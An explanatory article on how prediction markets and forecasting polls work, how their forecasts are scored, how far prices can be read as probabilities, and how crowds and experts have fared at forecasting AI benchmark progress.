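# Prediction markets on AI capabilities and incidents: their record and their blind spots

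## What prediction markets and crowd forecasts are and how they are scored

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens, so a contract's price can be read as a rough probability of the event. For a long time people traded mostly on elections and economic figures, but they now also trade on AI questions, such as which company will have the best model at the end of the year or when an AI developer will go public. Other crowds forecast without trading. Forecasting sites ask their members for probabilities and score the answers, and research institutes put similar questions to panels of experts. Each method produces an aggregated forecast, which combines many people's forecasts into one probability or range.

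In 2007 Kenneth Arrow, Daniel Kahneman and other scholars argued that prediction markets could "substantially improve public and private decision-making", as Dan Schwarz recounts in the magazine Asterisk (2026). Google, Microsoft and the CIA all ran small trials of internal markets. According to Pew Research Center's *Prediction markets' trading volume doubled between May and July* (2026), monthly trading on the two largest public exchanges, Kalshi and Polymarket, rose from $0.8 billion in July 2024 to $53 billion in July 2026.

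### A contract and its price

The basic contract is the one that Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, call "winner-take-all": it costs some amount and pays, say, a dollar if and only if the event occurs. Suppose that a contract pays a dollar if a certain company has the top-ranked AI model on 31 December, and that it trades at 30 cents. A trader who puts the chance at 45% buys one. If the company comes out on top she receives a dollar, a profit of 70 cents. Otherwise she receives nothing and has lost her 30 cents. Her expected profit is

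0.45 × $0.70 − 0.55 × $0.30 = $0.15,

which is simply the gap between her probability and the price. A buyer who believes *q* and pays *p* always expects *q* − *p* per contract. Fifteen cents on an outlay of thirty is an expected return of 50%, though no single contract ever returns 50%. This one returns either 233% or minus 100%.

For someone to buy a Yes contract, another trader has to take the other side by buying a No, and the two prices add up to a dollar. On Polymarket, for instance, a Yes at 60 cents is equivalent to a No at 40 (Qin and Yang, 2026, *Polymarket-v1 Database*). In the example, the No costs 70 cents. A second trader, who thinks the company has only a 20% chance, values the No at 80 cents and expects to make 10 cents by buying it. Both traders expect a profit, but whatever one gains, the other loses. Neither has to wait until the end of the year. If good news raises the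 Yes to 40 cents in October, the first trader can sell for a 10-cent profit.

Kalshi lists a real contract of this kind, on which AI will be the best at the end of 2026. Lance!'s *Mercado de previsão sobre quem vai dominar a IA em 2026* (2026) reported that on 14 August 2026 traders gave Anthropic's Claude about a 66% chance, OpenAI's ChatGPT 14.5% and xAI's Grok 9.4%. These figures are approximate because buyers pay slightly more than sellers receive. Fees, long waits for payout and traders' taste for long shots can also keep a price from matching the probability.

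### Why a price might be accurate

One argument for trusting prediction market prices is decades older than the markets. Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that the knowledge an economy needs is always scattered among separate people in incomplete and often contradictory pieces. In his example, tin becomes scarce, either because someone has found a new use for it or because a source of supply has gone. The price rises, and the people who use tin use less of it without needing to know the cause, even if only a handful of people anywhere know it.

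Hayek was arguing against central planning and did not discuss forecasting, so applying his tin example to predicting events is an analogy, though a fairly close one. An engineer may know that a new model is doing well in training, a chip buyer may know that deliveries are late, and an academic may know that a benchmark (a standard test for AI systems) is full of faulty questions. If each of them trades, each moves the price a little, and anyone who sees the price benefits somewhat from all three facts without learning any of them.

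Hayek leaves open why people should reveal what they know honestly. The economist Robin Hanson offers an answer in *Issues In Information Market Design*, which treats prediction markets as tools mainly for aggregating information, whereas other markets exist to hedge risk or to entertain. In ordinary conversation it is hard to know whom to believe, but a trader has to stake money on an opinion, which gives others a reason to take it seriously. People who know little have an incentive to stay quiet, and people who overrate their own knowledge find out by losing money. However, a buyer can convey only that the estimate should be at least as high as the price they paid, and their reasons remain private.

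The profit motive can also push prices toward accuracy, even if traders don't care about accuracy itself. If events priced at 30 cents happen 45% of the time, anyone who notices can buy at an average gain of 15 cents a contract, and the buying pushes the price up until the gain is gone.

A prediction market needs someone to lose money, however. Hanson points out that rational people should not trade merely to bet against one another, even when they know different things, because a stranger's eagerness to sell is a reason not to buy. Informed traders come to a market because other people trade there for fun or to push the price. Without such people, a sponsor can pay for an automated market maker, a program that is always ready to trade and loses a little, on average, to those who bring new information. A market made up only of careful experts might see hardly any trades, so the presence of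 many gamblers is not by itself a reason to dismiss an exchange.

### The main venues

People trade with real money on Kalshi and Polymarket. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the American regulator of futures markets, oversees Kalshi. The commission does not oversee Polymarket's international exchange, which Americans can reach only by disguising their location, according to Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months* (2026). Polymarket opened a regulated American branch in late 2025, and by July 2026 it handled 39% of the company's trading.

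The two companies also decide outcomes differently. Every contract has resolution criteria, the written rules for how a question is settled, by what source and by what date. At Kalshi, an employee applies these rules, according to *Mantic Monday*, a column by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten. At Polymarket, holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote on the outcome, and voters on the losing side forfeit their stake to the winners.

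Manifold runs on play money. Its users can create a market on any topic, as Collins notes in *Prediction markets*, whereas the real-money exchanges choose their own questions. Manifold therefore suits questions too specialised to interest a company that earns money from trading. Its traders compete for standing on the site, which is motivation enough for some people, though others would be more motivated by money.

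Metaculus is a prediction poll, though journalists often call it a market. Members state probabilities directly, the site scores them on accuracy, and a formula combines their answers. Because nobody buys anything, members don't have to lock up money for years to make a forecast about 2035, and wealth gives them no extra influence. For questions about when something will happen, members can spread their probability across a range of dates. Schwarz, the site's former chief technology officer, writes in Asterisk that Metaculus has produced thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over more than ten years, with minimal effect on institutions.

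Hypermind, a French company, runs forecasting contests for clients and pays prizes to the entrants with the best records. Entrants do not stake their own money.

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped to found, uses selected panels instead of an open crowd. It recruits subject specialists and superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. The term comes from a contest that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran from 2011 to 2015. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers entered a team of volunteers, picked roughly the top 2% each year, and found that most of them continued to forecast well. The contest's questions were mainly about politics, conflict and economics, and most closed within a year or so. A superforecaster's record is therefore good evidence of skill at short-term questions about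 world affairs, but much weaker evidence of skill at forecasting AI in 2040.

### How to score a forecast

A single outcome cannot prove a forecast of 25% right or wrong, so judging a forecaster requires many questions and a rule for combining the results.

A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration matters a good deal to anyone who has to act on a forecast, but it is easy to achieve without knowing which events are more likely. If three of ten questions resolve Yes, a forecaster who gave all ten 30% is perfectly calibrated but has not helped anyone tell the questions apart. One who gave 90% to those three and 10% to the other seven is slightly too cautious, and so less well calibrated, but far more useful.

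The Brier score captures both qualities. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, averaged over questions, and lower is better. In the example the first forecaster scores 0.21 and the second 0.01. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25, a handy reference point that Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, also gives. (Some researchers follow Brier's original formula, which adds up the error on Yes and the error on No and so doubles every figure. It is worth checking which version an author uses before comparing scores.)

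The log score is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, so lower is again better. It penalizes confident errors heavily. If an event happens after one forecaster gave it 1% and another gave it 0.1%, their Brier scores are nearly the same, at 0.980 and 0.998, but their log scores are 4.6 and 6.9. A forecaster who had said 0% would get an infinite penalty. The choice of score therefore matters for rare events, where the whole dispute may be over whether the chance is one in a hundred or one in a thousand.

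Both are proper scoring rules, which means forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. If the true chance of an event is *q* and the forecaster says *p*, the expected Brier score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which equals *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². The first term is due to luck, which no forecaster can remove. The second is the forecaster's error, which is zero only when *p* equals *q*.

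Now take two forecasters and one question. Ann says 10% and Ben says 25%.

| | Brier, event happens | Brier, event does not happen | Log, event happens | Log, event does not happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann (10%) | 0.81 | 0.01 | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| Ben (25%) | 0.56 | 0.06 | 1.39 | 0.29 |

Ben wins clearly on both scores if the event happens, and Ann wins by a little if it does not. A single outcome does not show who the better forecaster was. If Ben was exactly right that the chance was 25%, the event still fails to happen three times in four, and each time Ann gets the better score despite being wrong. A No is 90% likely if Ann is right and 75% likely if Ben is, so it favours Ann by only 1.2 to 1. A Yes favours Ben by 2.5 to 1, which is stronger evidence but would not persuade anyone who had good reasons to side with Ann.

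Adding questions makes it more likely that the better forecaster gets the better score, but the improvement is slow. If the pair repeat their forecasts of 10% and 25% on twenty separate questions, each with a true chance of 25%, Ann still comes out ahead about 23% of the time. With a hundred questions, the figure drops to about 4%. These figures assume that the outcomes are independent, but AI outcomes often are not. One strong new model can pass the thresholds on six benchmarks in the same month, so a forecaster who got all six questions right may have been right about only one thing.

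Scores from different sets of questions are not comparable. A person who says 2% to a hundred far-fetched events, none of which happens, earns a Brier score of 0.0004 but has shown little forecasting skill. Timing also affects scores, because forecasting is usually easier a week before the deadline than a year before. Schwarz accounted for this in Asterisk by using each market's price at 7, 30 and 90 days before settlement. He could not compare the real-money exchanges with Manifold and Metaculus because too few of their questions overlapped. He concludes that large exchanges may be more accurate than older methods, but that their operators have not demonstrated it.

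### How little of the money is on AI

Schwarz examined the markets on Kalshi and Polymarket from January 2024 to early March 2026 and kept those that could in principle inform somebody. These included dozens of AI markets, with $25 million in volume, about which labs would have the top models on certain dates. Markets on wars and other risks drew $3.8 billion.

Later and broader counts give similar results, although none isolates AI. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, sorted $23.67 billion of purchases made on Polymarket between November 2022 and March 2026. The "Tech" category accounted for $260.2 million, or 1.1%. AI's share must be smaller, unless the dataset puts many AI questions under other headings, such as finance. The share is lower by number of markets. In Qin and Yang's archive of Polymarket, which runs to April 2026, science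 and technology account for 3,969 of about 1.01 million standard yes/no markets, or about 0.4%. On Kalshi, science and technology made up 0.3% of trading in the week ending 4 January 2026, compared with 92.5% for sport, according to DeFi Rate's *Prediction Markets Record All-Time High $5.3B Volume to End 2025*.

These shares are more reliable than the dollar totals, because analysts count volume in different ways. Qin and Yang put Polymarket's lifetime volume at $60.9 billion in nominal terms and $28.6 billion after removing records that the platform's order routing creates.

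AI trading has grown since Schwarz's count, but so have the exchanges. According to Lance!, the Kalshi market on the best AI at the end of 2026 alone had passed $8.7 million by mid-August. Based on monthly figures from Pew Research Center, sport made up about 79% of trading on Kalshi and Polymarket in July 2026, or about $42 billion, a total raised by the football World Cup. At that rate, sports trading reached $8.7 million in under ten minutes. After the tournament, sports contracts, including combined bets, still made up about 85% of Kalshi's volume in the 30 days to 20 November, according to UA.News' *Institutional trading volumes on prediction market platform Kalshi rose 4,124%*.

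Prediction markets about the AI industry attract more money when they concern shares. After Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, markets on details of the offering, such as its date, stock exchange and lead bank, drew tens of millions of dollars within days, according to The Korea Times' *Prediction market bets set the tone for Anthropic's much-awaited IPO* (2026). That may well exceed the total Schwarz had found in markets on the models themselves, but none of these bets forecast what an AI system will be able to do.

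Alexander made a related complaint in Astral Codex Ten in January 2026. His list of questions behind important disagreements began with whether the AI bubble will pop, whether building ever larger models will lead to human-level general intelligence, and whether AI will be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its makers did not intend. Some such questions have a long horizon (the time between a forecast and the date its question is settled), and others are hard to settle at all. He thought both problems could be solved, but saw little reason for the exchanges to try while sport was so profitable.

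## How far a market price can be read as a probability

AI makes up so little of the trading on the large exchanges that most of what researchers know about reading prices as probabilities comes from markets on elections, sport, weather and cryptocurrency. In those markets, events with higher prices happen more often, though not always as often as the price suggests. Contracts that cost a few cents tend to be overpriced, and prices tend to be too close to 50% when settlement is a long way off.

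### Whose probability a price is

People buy when they think a price is too low. That explains which way a price moves, but not where it stops if traders keep disagreeing. *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (Manski, 2005) works out the case in which each trader has a fixed budget and cares only about expected profit. Such a trader puts the whole budget on Yes if the price is below her own probability and on No if it is above.

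Suppose the price settles at 30 cents. In each matched pair, the Yes buyer puts up 30 cents and the No buyer 70, so the Yes buyers must hold 30% of the money. The price therefore shows that traders with 30% of the money think the chance is above 30%, but not how far above. If they think it is barely above 30% and everyone else thinks the event is impossible, the average belief is about 9%. If they are certain of the event and everyone else puts the chance just under 30%, the average is about 51%. In general, if beliefs are unrelated to budgets, the average lies between *p*² and 2*p* − *p*², where *p* is the price in dollars.

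Manski pointed out that this range narrows near 0 and 1. At a price of 5 cents, it runs from 0.25% to 9.75%. That is narrow in percentage points, but the top is 39 times the bottom, so the narrowing is little help to someone assessing the risk of a rare disaster.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that the result depends on people staking everything on even the slightest edge. More cautious traders bet more when the edge is bigger. In their main model, traders maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth. At price *p*, a trader with wealth *y* and belief *q* buys *y*(*q* − *p*) / [*p*(1 − *p*)] contracts (a negative number means selling). Since this amount is proportional to both wealth and the gap between belief and price, purchases and sales balance only when the price equals the average belief, weighted by wealth.

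Under other attitudes to risk, the price differs from the average belief, but usually not by much. When Wolfers and Zitzewitz spread beliefs over a ten-point range, the price was typically within a percentage point of the average. The gap grew when beliefs were more scattered and when prices were near 0 or 1. They also applied the model to the 2004 American election. On the eve of the vote, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost 55 cents, and polls found that 62% of the public thought he was more likely to win. Every set of assumptions they fitted to those two facts gave an average belief close to 55%. This was a fairly easy test, though, because in theory the gap is smallest when prices are near 50 cents.

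Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) had already given a blunter answer in response to Manski's first draft. It argued that a price need not equal the average belief as long as it predicts the event well, and that Manski had not offered a way of pooling opinions that predicts better. This seems right for a reader who cares about the event and not about the traders. But it means that the reader has to decide whether to trust a price by checking how well similar prices have predicted events.

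### What prices have meant in practice

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, compared prices with outcomes in 353 million trades, covering 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025. Le sorted the Kalshi trades by subject, by time left before closing and by size, which made 216 groups. For each group Le fitted the line

log odds of the outcome = *a* + *b* × log odds of the price,

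where the odds are the probability divided by one minus the probability. If *a* is 0 and *b* is 1, prices match frequencies. A slope *b* above 1 means that prices sit too close to 50%, and a slope below 1 means that they are too extreme.

The table shows roughly how often a 70-cent Kalshi contract should pay out, calculated from Le's slope for each subject and horizon without the intercept *a*.

| Subject | Last hour | Two days to a week before | More than a month before |
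|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 76% | 83% | 81% |
| Sport | 72% | 71% | 81% |
| Cryptocurrency | 70% | 72% | 76% |
| Finance | 69% | 71% | 73% |
| Weather | 64% | 73% | 76% |
| Entertainment | 67% | 71% | 69% |

Most of the middle column is close to 70%, so those prices can be read as probabilities with little error. Politics is the exception at every horizon shown. Le checked this with a method that does not assume a straight line and found that political contracts priced at 75 cents paid out about 89% of the time. Political prices on Polymarket were also too close to 50%.

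Le suggests that politics attracts people with strong and opposite convictions, and that because both sides keep buying, the price stays nearer the middle than the evidence warrants. This resembles Manski's model, in which confident people who are wrong still move the price in proportion to their money. The data on trade size partly fit this explanation. In Kalshi's political markets the slope was 1.19 for trades of a single contract and 1.74 for trades of more than a hundred, so the large trades were at prices further from the truth. In other subjects size hardly mattered, and on Polymarket the political size effect was too uncertain to rely on. Fees do not explain the pattern, since they averaged a little over a cent per contract in every subject. Le presents the explanation as a hypothesis, and the data contain no direct measure of traders' convictions.

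Many political contracts are also not independent, because one election night settles hundreds of them together. The 4.9 million political trades on Kalshi concern only about 850 separate events. Le still found the political bias after accounting for this, but about half of the variation in slopes across the 216 groups was noise.

The study has no category for AI. Technology launches fall under "Other" on Polymarket, which Le did not analyse separately. Readers also can't apply the correction for politics to AI, because Le's model did poorly at predicting a subject it had not been fitted to. The pattern most likely to hold for AI is the drift toward 50% at long horizons, which appeared in five of the six subjects.

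### Contracts that cost a few cents

Le excluded prices below 5 cents and above 95 cents, where many AI contracts trade. For example, a market on which company will have the best model lists one or two favourites and several outsiders.

*Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) examined 46,282 Kalshi contracts that closed between 2021 and April 2025, using each contract's last price and its daily prices from up to ten days earlier. Prices were informative and grew more accurate as closing approached. But people who bought contracts at 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money on average, while those who paid more than 50 cents made a small profit.

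A price can be close to the true probability even when buyers lose heavily. If 5-cent contracts pay out $1 only 2% of the time, buyers lose 60% of their money on average, but the price is only three percentage points too high. That error is trivial for guessing which company will lead but serious for deciding how much to spend on preventing an accident.

The mistake is also hard to profit from. To bet against that 5-cent contract, a trader pays 95 cents for the No and gains 3 cents on average, before fees, with a 2% chance of losing the 95 cents. Bürgi and colleagues reproduced the pattern with a model in which traders disagree modestly and slightly overrate small chances. People who accepted an offer already on the exchange lost an average of 31%, compared with about 10% for people who posted an offer and waited.

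On Polymarket, whether cheap contracts lose money on average depends on how one weights them. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that purchases below 10 cents lost 19% of the money spent, though the margin of error includes zero. When they gave each contract equal weight, the loss was 6%. When they grouped related contracts, such as all the candidates in one election, and gave each group equal weight, cheap contracts gained 4%. The losses were concentrated in events with many contracts and in those where people spent the most on long shots.

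Their "Tech" category comes closest to evidence on AI. Cheap contracts there lost about 21% on average, counting each contract equally, with a 95% interval from 6% to 36%. If the loss were the same at every low price, a 5-cent contract would have about a 4% chance of paying out. It is therefore reasonable to treat the prices of unlikely outcomes in an AI market as slightly too high, but Kalshi's figure of 60% is probably too large a discount.

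### The cost of waiting

Some mispricing persists because correcting it would tie up money for years. Suppose a contract pays $1 in four years, and a trader thinks the event has a 5% chance and can earn 5% a year elsewhere. A dollar paid in four years is worth 1/1.05⁴, or about 82 cents, today. To her, a Yes is therefore worth about 4 cents (0.05 × 82) and a No about 78 cents (0.95 × 82). She buys Yes only below about 4 cents and No only when Yes costs more than about 22 cents, so she has no reason to correct a price between the two.

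At any price between 4 and 22 cents, the trader does better by leaving her money in the bank. If everyone shares her view, the contract can stay at 15 cents for months because no one has a reason to correct it, and a newspaper may report a 15% chance even though no trader believes that figure.

The width of this dead zone is one dollar minus the present value of a dollar, whatever the trader believes. At 5% interest, that is about 1 cent for three months, 5 cents for a year, 18 cents for four years and 39 cents for ten. The trader's belief determines where the zone lies. In a four-year market, someone who believes the probability is 50% won't trade between 41 and 59 cents, so the price may be wrong in either direction. Someone who believes it is 5% will leave a price uncorrected if it is up to 17 points too high, but only up to one point too low. For someone who believes it is 95%, these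 limits are reversed. Uncorrected errors therefore tend to put prices too close to 50%.

Page and Clemen (2013) described this mechanism in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* and tested it on more than 500,000 transactions in 1,787 markets. Prices were reasonably well calibrated near expiry but leaned clearly toward 50% for distant events. Le's long-horizon results are consistent with this. However, lost interest cannot fully explain the bias, because Bürgi and colleagues found overpriced long shots within ten days of closing, when the interest at stake is a fraction of a cent.

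Kalshi and Polymarket now pay interest on open positions, which narrows the gap. If an exchange paid 4% in the example, the trader would give up only one percentage point a year by betting, and her thresholds would move to about 5 and 9 cents. At 5% the gap would close, except for traders who expected to earn more elsewhere, such as in shares. Selling before settlement helps only if she expects other people to come to share her view soon.

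A price of 10 or 15 cents on an event in the 2030s is weak evidence that anyone thinks the chance is that high, though the same price on an event next month is stronger evidence.

### Whether and when

Many contracts cover whether an event will happen by a given date. A low price can mean that traders think the event is unlikely ever to happen, or that they expect it after that date.

*Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) separates whether traders expect an event from when they expect it, using Polymarket, which often lists one question with several deadlines. Its main example is the American strike on Iran of 28 February 2026. A week earlier, the contract for a strike by 28 February traded at 20 cents, the one for 31 March at 63 and the one for 31 December at 75. Anyone who saw only the first price might have concluded that traders doubted there would be a strike at all. Together,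 the prices implied a 20% chance of a strike within the week, 43% for March, 12% for the rest of the year and 25% for no strike by the end of December.

A reader who has only one distant contract can roughly estimate the near-term probability by assuming the same chance every day. The March contract implied a 37% chance of getting through 38 days without a strike. The chance of getting through the first seven is then 0.37 raised to the power 7/38, or about 83%, which leaves a 17% chance of a strike that week. The traders' own figure for that week was 20%, so it added little to this estimate.

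This turned out to be typical. Fan and colleagues grouped 1,551 contracts on geopolitical events into 338 such sets of deadlines and used the log score to measure how much the prices improved on simpler forecasts. Only about an eighth of the improvement came from predicting when an event would happen, and the rest came from predicting whether it would. The margin of error on the timing part includes zero, so even that eighth is uncertain.

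They also dated 208 unscheduled events by the first report on the web. Of the 193 with a contract trading a day before that report, 56% had a price of at least 50 cents. For 51 scheduled interest-rate decisions by central banks, the figure was 100%. (For each event they followed the most heavily traded contract.) Diplomatic talks and calls had a median price of 97 cents a day ahead, compared with 32 cents for military strikes. Prices were also wrong in the other direction. In mid-January, the contract for a strike on Iran by the end of that month reached 78 cents, but it settled as No.

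Combining the deadlines helps somewhat. Fan and colleagues counted any probability of at least 50% that an event would happen within seven days as a warning. Warnings based on a single contract were right 24% of the time, while those based on the full set of deadlines were right 45% of the time but caught fewer of the events. All of this evidence is about geopolitical events, but a market on whether a company will release a model by June has the same form, and its price can be misread in the same way.

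### Exchanges against election models

Market prices can be imperfect and still be the best forecast available. Elections are the best test of whether they are, because statisticians publish their own probabilities for the same races.

The older evidence compares markets with polls. Berg, Nelson and Rietz (2008), in *Prediction Market Accuracy in the Long Run*, compared 964 national polls from the American presidential elections of 1988 to 2004 with prices on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small academic exchange. The market was closer to the final vote split 74% of the time. But a poll measures opinion on the day it is taken, so any sensible forecast made months before a vote should beat it. Comparing the market with a statistical model that adjusts the polls is a harder test.

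*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) makes that comparison for the final month of the 2024 campaign, partly with trading data that Kalshi supplied. It uses averages of daily Brier scores (lower is better).

| | Presidency, national | Seven battleground states | 19 Senate races | 24 House districts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | 0.185 | 0.182 | 0.090 | 0.241 |
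| Polymarket | 0.166 | 0.167 | 0.090 | 0.229 (16 districts) |
| FiveThirtyEight's model | 0.252 | 0.230 | 0.094 | 0.192 |
| The Economist's model | 0.252 | 0.213 | 0.108 | – |

The exchanges clearly beat the models in the presidential contests, barely beat them in the Senate, and lost to them in the House. Crane and Strumpf also imagined a trader who trusted a model's forecast and bet one contract a day against Kalshi's price. She would have lost at least 92% of her stakes in the national race whichever model she followed, but would have gained 58% in the House districts by following FiveThirtyEight.

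The presidential result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the thirty daily scores in the average all concern one event, the national race. The large exchanges gave Donald Trump a 57% to 60% chance of winning, and the models gave him 50% or 51%. His victory therefore favours the exchanges over the models by about 1.2 to 1, no more than a single No favoured Ann over Ben in the earlier example. The seven battleground states add less evidence than their number suggests, since Trump won them all and the same national swing moved them together.

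Markets and poll-based models performed more evenly in the midterms of November 2026, though no single contest settles much on its own. According to Hindustan Times' *US midterms 2026* (2026), average market prices on election day put the Democrats' chances at 77.3% in the Senate and 94% in the House, while the models put them at 80.2% and 96.2%. The Democrats won both, so this time the models were slightly closer. Kalshi did better in Ohio's Senate race. WVXU's *Prediction markets, polls took different paths to the right answers* (2026) reports that its price for Sherrod Brown, who won, climbed to 70% by 1 November, while the forecasting firm Decision Desk HQ never had him above 57% in the preceding weeks. But in South Carolina, traders gave the Republican Darline Graham a 70% chance on the day she lost, according to *Prediction markets get Democratic win right, with a few surprises* (2026).

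The exchanges prefer to advertise a simpler statistic, how often the favourite won. Kalshi announced that it had called 98% of the midterm races correctly, according to UA.News' *Kalshi claims 98% accuracy in US election forecasts*. The company counted a race as correct if the favourite at 5 p.m. on election day went on to win, and it included only races that already had a declared winner. Ross Dalke, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, objected that such races may be the easier ones and that many were predictable anyway. The statistic also treats a 51% favourite and a 99% favourite alike, so it doesn't measure calibration. Polymarket has advertised 90.4% accuracy a month before settlement on the same principle. Fan and colleagues note that 74% of its settled yes/no markets ended in No, so someone who always answered No would score 74%.

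### Whether more trading makes a price better

The House district markets where Kalshi did badly had opened only six days before the vote and had drawn $236,000 in total, compared with $10 million for the Senate races. Crane and Strumpf suspect that there was too little money in these markets to make accurate pricing worth the effort, though they concede that a single bad week could produce the same result.

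Larger samples give mixed evidence on whether heavier trading makes prices more accurate. Schwarz reported in Asterisk that markets with more trading were more accurate among those lasting 90 days or longer, about a quarter of his sample. He found no significant relationship in shorter markets. He suggests this may be because the busiest short markets are on entertaining subjects that attract poorly informed traders, or because high volume can come from a few people betting thousands of dollars each. Bürgi and colleagues used Kalshi prices only from the last ten days before closing and split the contracts into five groups by volume. The bias was largest in the group with the least trading, but it did not clearly shrink as volume rose among the other four. Fan and colleagues saw no sign that heavily traded contracts gave earlier warning of geopolitical events.

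A large trading volume therefore justifies somewhat more trust in the price of a contract that runs for many months, but little more in one that closes next week. Even for the longer contracts, volume is only correlated with accuracy, and popular questions may be easier to forecast for other reasons.

Prices in very thin markets are harder to read as probabilities. When Kalshi opened in July 2021, it ran weekly contracts on COVID-19 cases and vaccinations, which experts had long asked for. They drew an average of $8,000 each, which Schwarz considers too little to be credible. One contract was on whether German cases would exceed 35,000 in the week ending 28 December 2021. It was trading at 3% a week before the Omicron variant hit, and it settled as Yes. This one miss could have been bad luck, but Schwarz counts several large ones in the series. With so little money on the other side, a trader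 who had seen Omicron coming could not have earned much by betting on it.

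## How forecasts of AI capabilities have turned out

The large exchanges offer little scored evidence on AI capabilities, so the record comes mostly from contests, prediction polls and expert panels. In 2021 and 2022, most of these forecasters greatly underestimated progress on benchmarks. By 2025, one crowd's forecasts were close on several benchmarks, but it predicted only about half the revenue AI companies went on to earn.

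### MATH and MMLU

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned a contest on Hypermind with $5,000 in prizes for each of four benchmarks. Forecasters predicted the best score that any AI system would reach on each benchmark by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. MATH, which Steinhardt's group had built, consists of problems from mathematics competitions, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to postgraduate level. The other two test image and video recognition.

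When the contest opened, the best system solved 6.9% of the MATH problems. The crowd's central forecast for June 2022 was 12.7%, and the result was 50.3% (Steinhardt, *AI forecasting one year in*, 2022). On MMLU, the forecast was 57.1% and the result was about 68%. The crowd had given results this high a very low probability. Progress on video was also somewhat faster than forecast, while progress on the image benchmark, which measures resistance to deliberately misleading pictures, was somewhat slower.

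The size of the forecasting error on MATH was partly luck. The 50.3% came from a single system, Minerva, which its developers published on the day of the deadline. The previous record was about 7%, so if the deadline had been one day earlier, the crowd's forecast would have been too high. The crowd's more serious mistake was giving almost no probability to a jump of that size.

Hypermind's software limited how wide a range forecasters could enter, which may have made some of them look overconfident. Eli Lifland, one of the entrants, thought the limit might explain his poor result on the MMLU question. But he called his MATH forecast "quite poor" and doubted that a wider range would have been enough to fix it. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record. Samotsvety worked without the limit, but still gave only about a 25% chance that the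 best MATH score would be above 50.3% in 2026.

A year later the best MATH score was 69.6%. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt found that he and Metaculus had both forecast MATH and MMLU well. Hypermind's range for MATH contained the result, but its MMLU forecast was again far too low. Steinhardt ranked Metaculus about level with himself, followed by the AI experts in a separate tournament, then the superforecasters in that tournament, and finally Hypermind. The ranking is based on only two questions. The tournament had asked only about later years, so Steinhardt judged its entrants by how far their forecasts were from Metaculus's newer one, a method that could hardly have ranked them above Metaculus.

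### The Metaculus tournament

Two benchmarks are limited evidence of how well a crowd forecasts. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, had commissioned a much larger set of questions from Metaculus, with prizes and with horizons from six months to more than six years. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) scored the crowd's final forecasts on the 69 of 111 questions that had settled clearly by June 2023.

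The average log score was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all Metaculus questions that ask for a number or a date. (In Metaculus's version of the score, unlike the one defined earlier, higher is better, and a forecaster who spreads probability evenly over the whole permitted range scores zero.) The crowd therefore did slightly better than blind guessing on average, but worse on about 30% of the questions. Prieto acknowledges that the AI questions may have been harder. But an earlier Metaculus series on AI, with a mix of top forecasters and AI safety experts, averaged 1.766 on 11 questions of the same type.

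To check for bias, Prieto looked at where each result fell within the crowd's distribution. If a crowd is unbiased, the results fall evenly across its percentiles, and over all 69 questions they did, but only because errors on different subjects cancelled out. The crowd had expected too little progress on benchmarks, and too much growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. It also slightly overestimated economic measures, such as the market value of technology companies, though that error could be chance.

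Prieto was wary of concluding that AI beats expectations on tests and disappoints everywhere else. Some of the computing questions were about a list of the world's fastest supercomputers, most of which run scientific simulations and have little to do with AI. The number of papers published in six months depends on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also settled before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, when there was much less AI business to measure.

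Scores were no better on questions with shorter horizons or more forecasters. Each question had between 25 and 100 forecasters, and adding more beyond about 30 may improve accuracy very little.

### Experts, superforecasters and trend lines

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 subject experts and superforecasters made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. Thirty-eight of its 172 questions have resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI results.

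| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four outcomes were independent, multiplying each column would give the probability of all four happening. That is about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and 1 in 500 for the experts, so the results would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But the outcomes are not independent, because a year of fast progress in language models makes all of them more likely.

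A forecaster might see a 10% chance of rapid progress and expect all four results if it comes and none if it doesn't. She would give each result 10%. Multiplying those probabilities gives 1 in 10,000, but she thinks the chance of seeing all four is 10%. When outcomes are this closely linked, the chance of all four equals the smallest of the separate probabilities. For the two groups, the smallest probabilities are 2.3% and 8.6%, which favours the experts by only 3.7 to 1. The strength of the evidence probably lies between 3.7 and 65, and nearer the low end, because advances in the same family of models produced all four results.

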